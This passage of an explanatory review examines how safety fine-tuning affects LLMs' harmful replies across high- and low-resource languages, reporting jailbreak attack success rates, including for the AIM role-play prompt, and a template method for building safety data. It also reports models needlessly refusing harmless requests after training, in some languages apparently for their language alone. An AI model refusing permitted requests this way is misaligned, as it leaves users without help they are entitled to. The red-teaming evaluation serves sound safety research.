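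The harmful rates also exclude irrelevant replies, which made up most of the output. Only 33% of the base model's replies were relevant in high-resource languages, and 25% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average relevance rate gives a rough share of all replies that were harmful. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this share from about 26% to 22% in high-resource languages and left it at 20% in low-resource ones. Meta's chat version had a higher share than the base model in high-resource languages, at 32%, because it answered many more prompts. Llama 2 was too weak outside English to show reliably how safety data affects a model that is competent in the language.

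### Fifteen safety examples per language

Deng and colleagues had used a stronger model and far less data. They had ChatGPT generate 50 English examples, 15 of them unsafe requests with safe replies and 35 ordinary requests with answers. ChatGPT then translated these into the nine other MultiJail languages, and the team fine-tuned it on all 500 examples. The average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95% for plain requests, and from 80.92% to 60.00% with the AIM role-play prompt.

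Training on 150 safety examples reduced unsafe replies to plain requests by about three-fifths. But every language in the test was also in the training data, so the Javanese examples may have contributed nothing to the improvement in Javanese.

Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples, using 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. The model became safer as the share rose, but its accuracy fell on two multilingual tests, one of commonsense questions and one of whether a sentence follows from another. They suspect that the safe replies were too short, since most only declined and briefly said why. Accuracy may also have fallen because a larger share of safety examples left fewer ordinary ones to keep the model useful. Because the share changed in all ten languages at once, the test doesn't show how the unsafe rate in any one language depends on the amount of safety data in that language.

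### Templates in 44 languages

In a much larger experiment, published in October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues deliberately left some languages out of training. The group, whose tests of large open models in up to 60 languages gave mixed results, also built a training set called MSafeTemp.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which makes safety data hard to produce automatically. The team avoided this problem by using templates. A model replaces the words that make a request forbidden with a labelled slot, then translates the resulting harmless-looking sentence. For example, if explaining how to repaint a garden gate were forbidden, the template would be "Explain how to repaint [forbidden object]". The model then fills the slot in the new language. A forbidden object gives a harmful request, and a permitted one, such as a toy boat, gives a harmless request with nearly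 the same wording. Some versions instead use groups, events or institutions that speakers of the language would know. A second model checks the results.

The training prompts are derived from 2,000 English originals and cover English and 43 other languages. The full mix has about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless ones with answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. If the harmful prompts were spread evenly, each language would have about 4,700. Apertus was trained on the full mix, while Llama and Olmo were trained on a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions.

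The team trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge labels them, and training makes the better answer more likely. The team then tested the models on HarmBench requests translated into the 43 trained languages and 16 held-out ones. These requests were not in the training data. "Before" refers to each developer's own instruction-tuned model.

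| Attack success | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

The fall in the trained languages overstates what their own data did, because the held-out languages improved without any. The extra benefit of having data in the language is roughly

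$$(b_T - a_T) - (b_H - a_H)$$

where $b$ and $a$ are the rates before and after, $T$ stands for trained languages and $H$ for held-out ones. This comes to 0.4 points for Apertus and 0.1 for Llama. For Olmo it is 9.7 points, but Olmo's trained languages started much higher and had further to fall. In proportion, its rate fell by 88% in the trained languages and 78% in the held-out ones.

Some of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian, for instance, is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no known relatives, and Apertus's unsafe rate in Basque still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Its rates in Georgian, Armenian and Welsh fell to 1.3% or less. This fits the evidence from activations that many languages share one refusal mechanism.

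### Hausa and Zulu

The averages hide two exceptions among the held-out languages. The table compares them with the three African languages in the training set.

| Attack success, before → after | In training? | Apertus | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
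| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

After training, Apertus was about five times as likely to comply unsafely in Hausa as in any of the three trained African languages, and about seven times as likely in Zulu. Without Hausa and Zulu, its average unsafe rate in held-out languages would be 1.4%, almost the same as in the trained languages. Zulu was also Llama's least safe language after training. Relatedness doesn't explain this, since Zulu and Swahili are both Bantu. Perhaps Apertus is too weak in Hausa and Zulu for its training in other languages to carry over.

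The "before" rates for Apertus are less certain than the "after" rates. Elsewhere in the paper, its "before" rate is 4.9% in Amharic, 9.6% in Yoruba and 7.7% in Zulu. If those figures are right, unsafe rates in the trained languages fell much less than in the table, and Zulu's rose slightly. Hausa looks better on the smaller set of prompts with local references, where Apertus's rate fell from 17.0% to zero.

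The clearest case of an unsafe rate rising after training in a language is Olmo in Amharic. Neuwinger and colleagues don't explain the increase. Before the training, Olmo's Amharic replies may have been too poor to count as harmful. The thousands of harmless Amharic examples may then have taught it to write usable Amharic faster than the refusals taught it when to decline. The increase could also be a judging error, since nobody checked the Amharic replies by hand.

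The results therefore suggest that training data in the language itself adds little where the model is already fairly proficient, but may matter a good deal in some of the languages where it is least proficient. The evidence for the second claim comes from two held-out languages, which the team did not choose at random.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the non-English data contributed. English was one of the 44 training languages, and no model in the main results was trained on only the English examples. Those examples alone might have produced much of the improvement in Basque, and even in French.

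### Harmless requests that the models refused

A model can lower its unsafe rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so Neuwinger and colleagues also tested the models on harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts. The table shows averages across the non-English languages.

| Harmless requests refused | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
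| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Apertus complied with far fewer harmful requests than at the start and also refused fewer harmless ones, so it got better at telling them apart. Olmo's safety gains came with a sevenfold rise in needless refusals.

Refusals of harmless requests rose more in some low-resource languages. In Yoruba, they rose from zero to 27.3% for Apertus and to 14.7% for Llama. In Swahili, Olmo's rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of the safety gain in these languages therefore came from indiscriminate refusal. In Hausa and Zulu, where Apertus had no safety examples, it refused none of the harmless requests after training. Its Yoruba examples may have trained it to refuse requests for being in Yoruba as well as for being harmful.

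These figures probably overstate the problem. When safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because the "harmless" version still seemed harmful to them. The experts reviewed prompts in 11 languages, none of them African or South Asian, so they did not check the labels in Yoruba and Swahili.

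Training also reduced some of the models' general ability. Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%.

The fall in attack success itself seems real. The team had two other judge models label a sample of replies from Apertus and Llama, and both found large falls in harmful replies. They agreed only moderately with the main judge (kappa of 0.40 and 0.46), mainly because the main judge was stricter.

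### Resource tiers after training

If missing safety data caused the whole gap between tiers, giving every tier the same kind of data should close it. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this indirectly by running the models on MultiJail.

| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| After | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The gap in unsafe rates between high- and low-resource languages shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, but the low tier's rate was still about four times the high tier's. The middle tier's rate, which had been close to the low tier's, fell nearly to the high tier's. The remaining gap between the high and low tiers is about a dozen replies out of 945 per tier, and one of the three low-resource languages, Javanese, was not in the training data.

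The experiment doesn't show how the unsafe rate changes with the number of safety examples, because every model learned from the same data. The closest comparison varies the share of safety data in the mix. The base version of Apertus had an attack success rate of 14.2%. Fine-tuning on the full mix, in which harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts had a weight of about a quarter, lowered it to 3.3%. Fine-tuning on those prompts alone, without the general examples, lowered it to 3.0%. These results suggest that the rate falls steeply at first and then levels off, but the starting point is rough, since a base model isn't trained to answer requests, and two shares are too few to show where the leveling begins. Removing the general examples also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 67.8% to 46.8%.

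### Changing the pretraining text

None of these fine-tuning experiments shows how adding ordinary text in a language would affect its unsafe rate. The closest test is a small comparison by Shen and colleagues, who applied the same multilingual fine-tuning to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual data.

| Harmful rate after fine-tuning | High-resource | Low-resource |
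|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| ALMA | 55.0% | 68.2% |

The extra text lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that more low-resource text in pretraining helps. But it is weak support for their view that scarce text causes the gap between the groups, because the gap stayed at 13.2 points. They say that ALMA's data includes low-resource languages, but the comparison doesn't separate the added text by language. If ALMA saw little or no extra Hausa or Kamba, the result doesn't show what such text would do.

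The contrast between the older and newer experiments is indirect evidence for their view. Safety examples in low-resource languages did little for Llama 2 but seem to have worked well in Swahili and Yoruba for all three newer models. Those models probably learned more of these languages in pretraining, as the explanation requires. But they also had far more safety examples, better translations and a different training method, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of pretraining text.

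None of the studies discussed so far added text in a single low-resource language while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would start with a model whose training data is open and continue pretraining several copies, each with a different amount of Yoruba but the same total amount of text. Two versions of each copy would then get the same safety training, except that only one version's training would include Yoruba examples. Counting harmful replies, refusals and deflections separately would show whether more Yoruba text makes the model safer or only better at answering any request.
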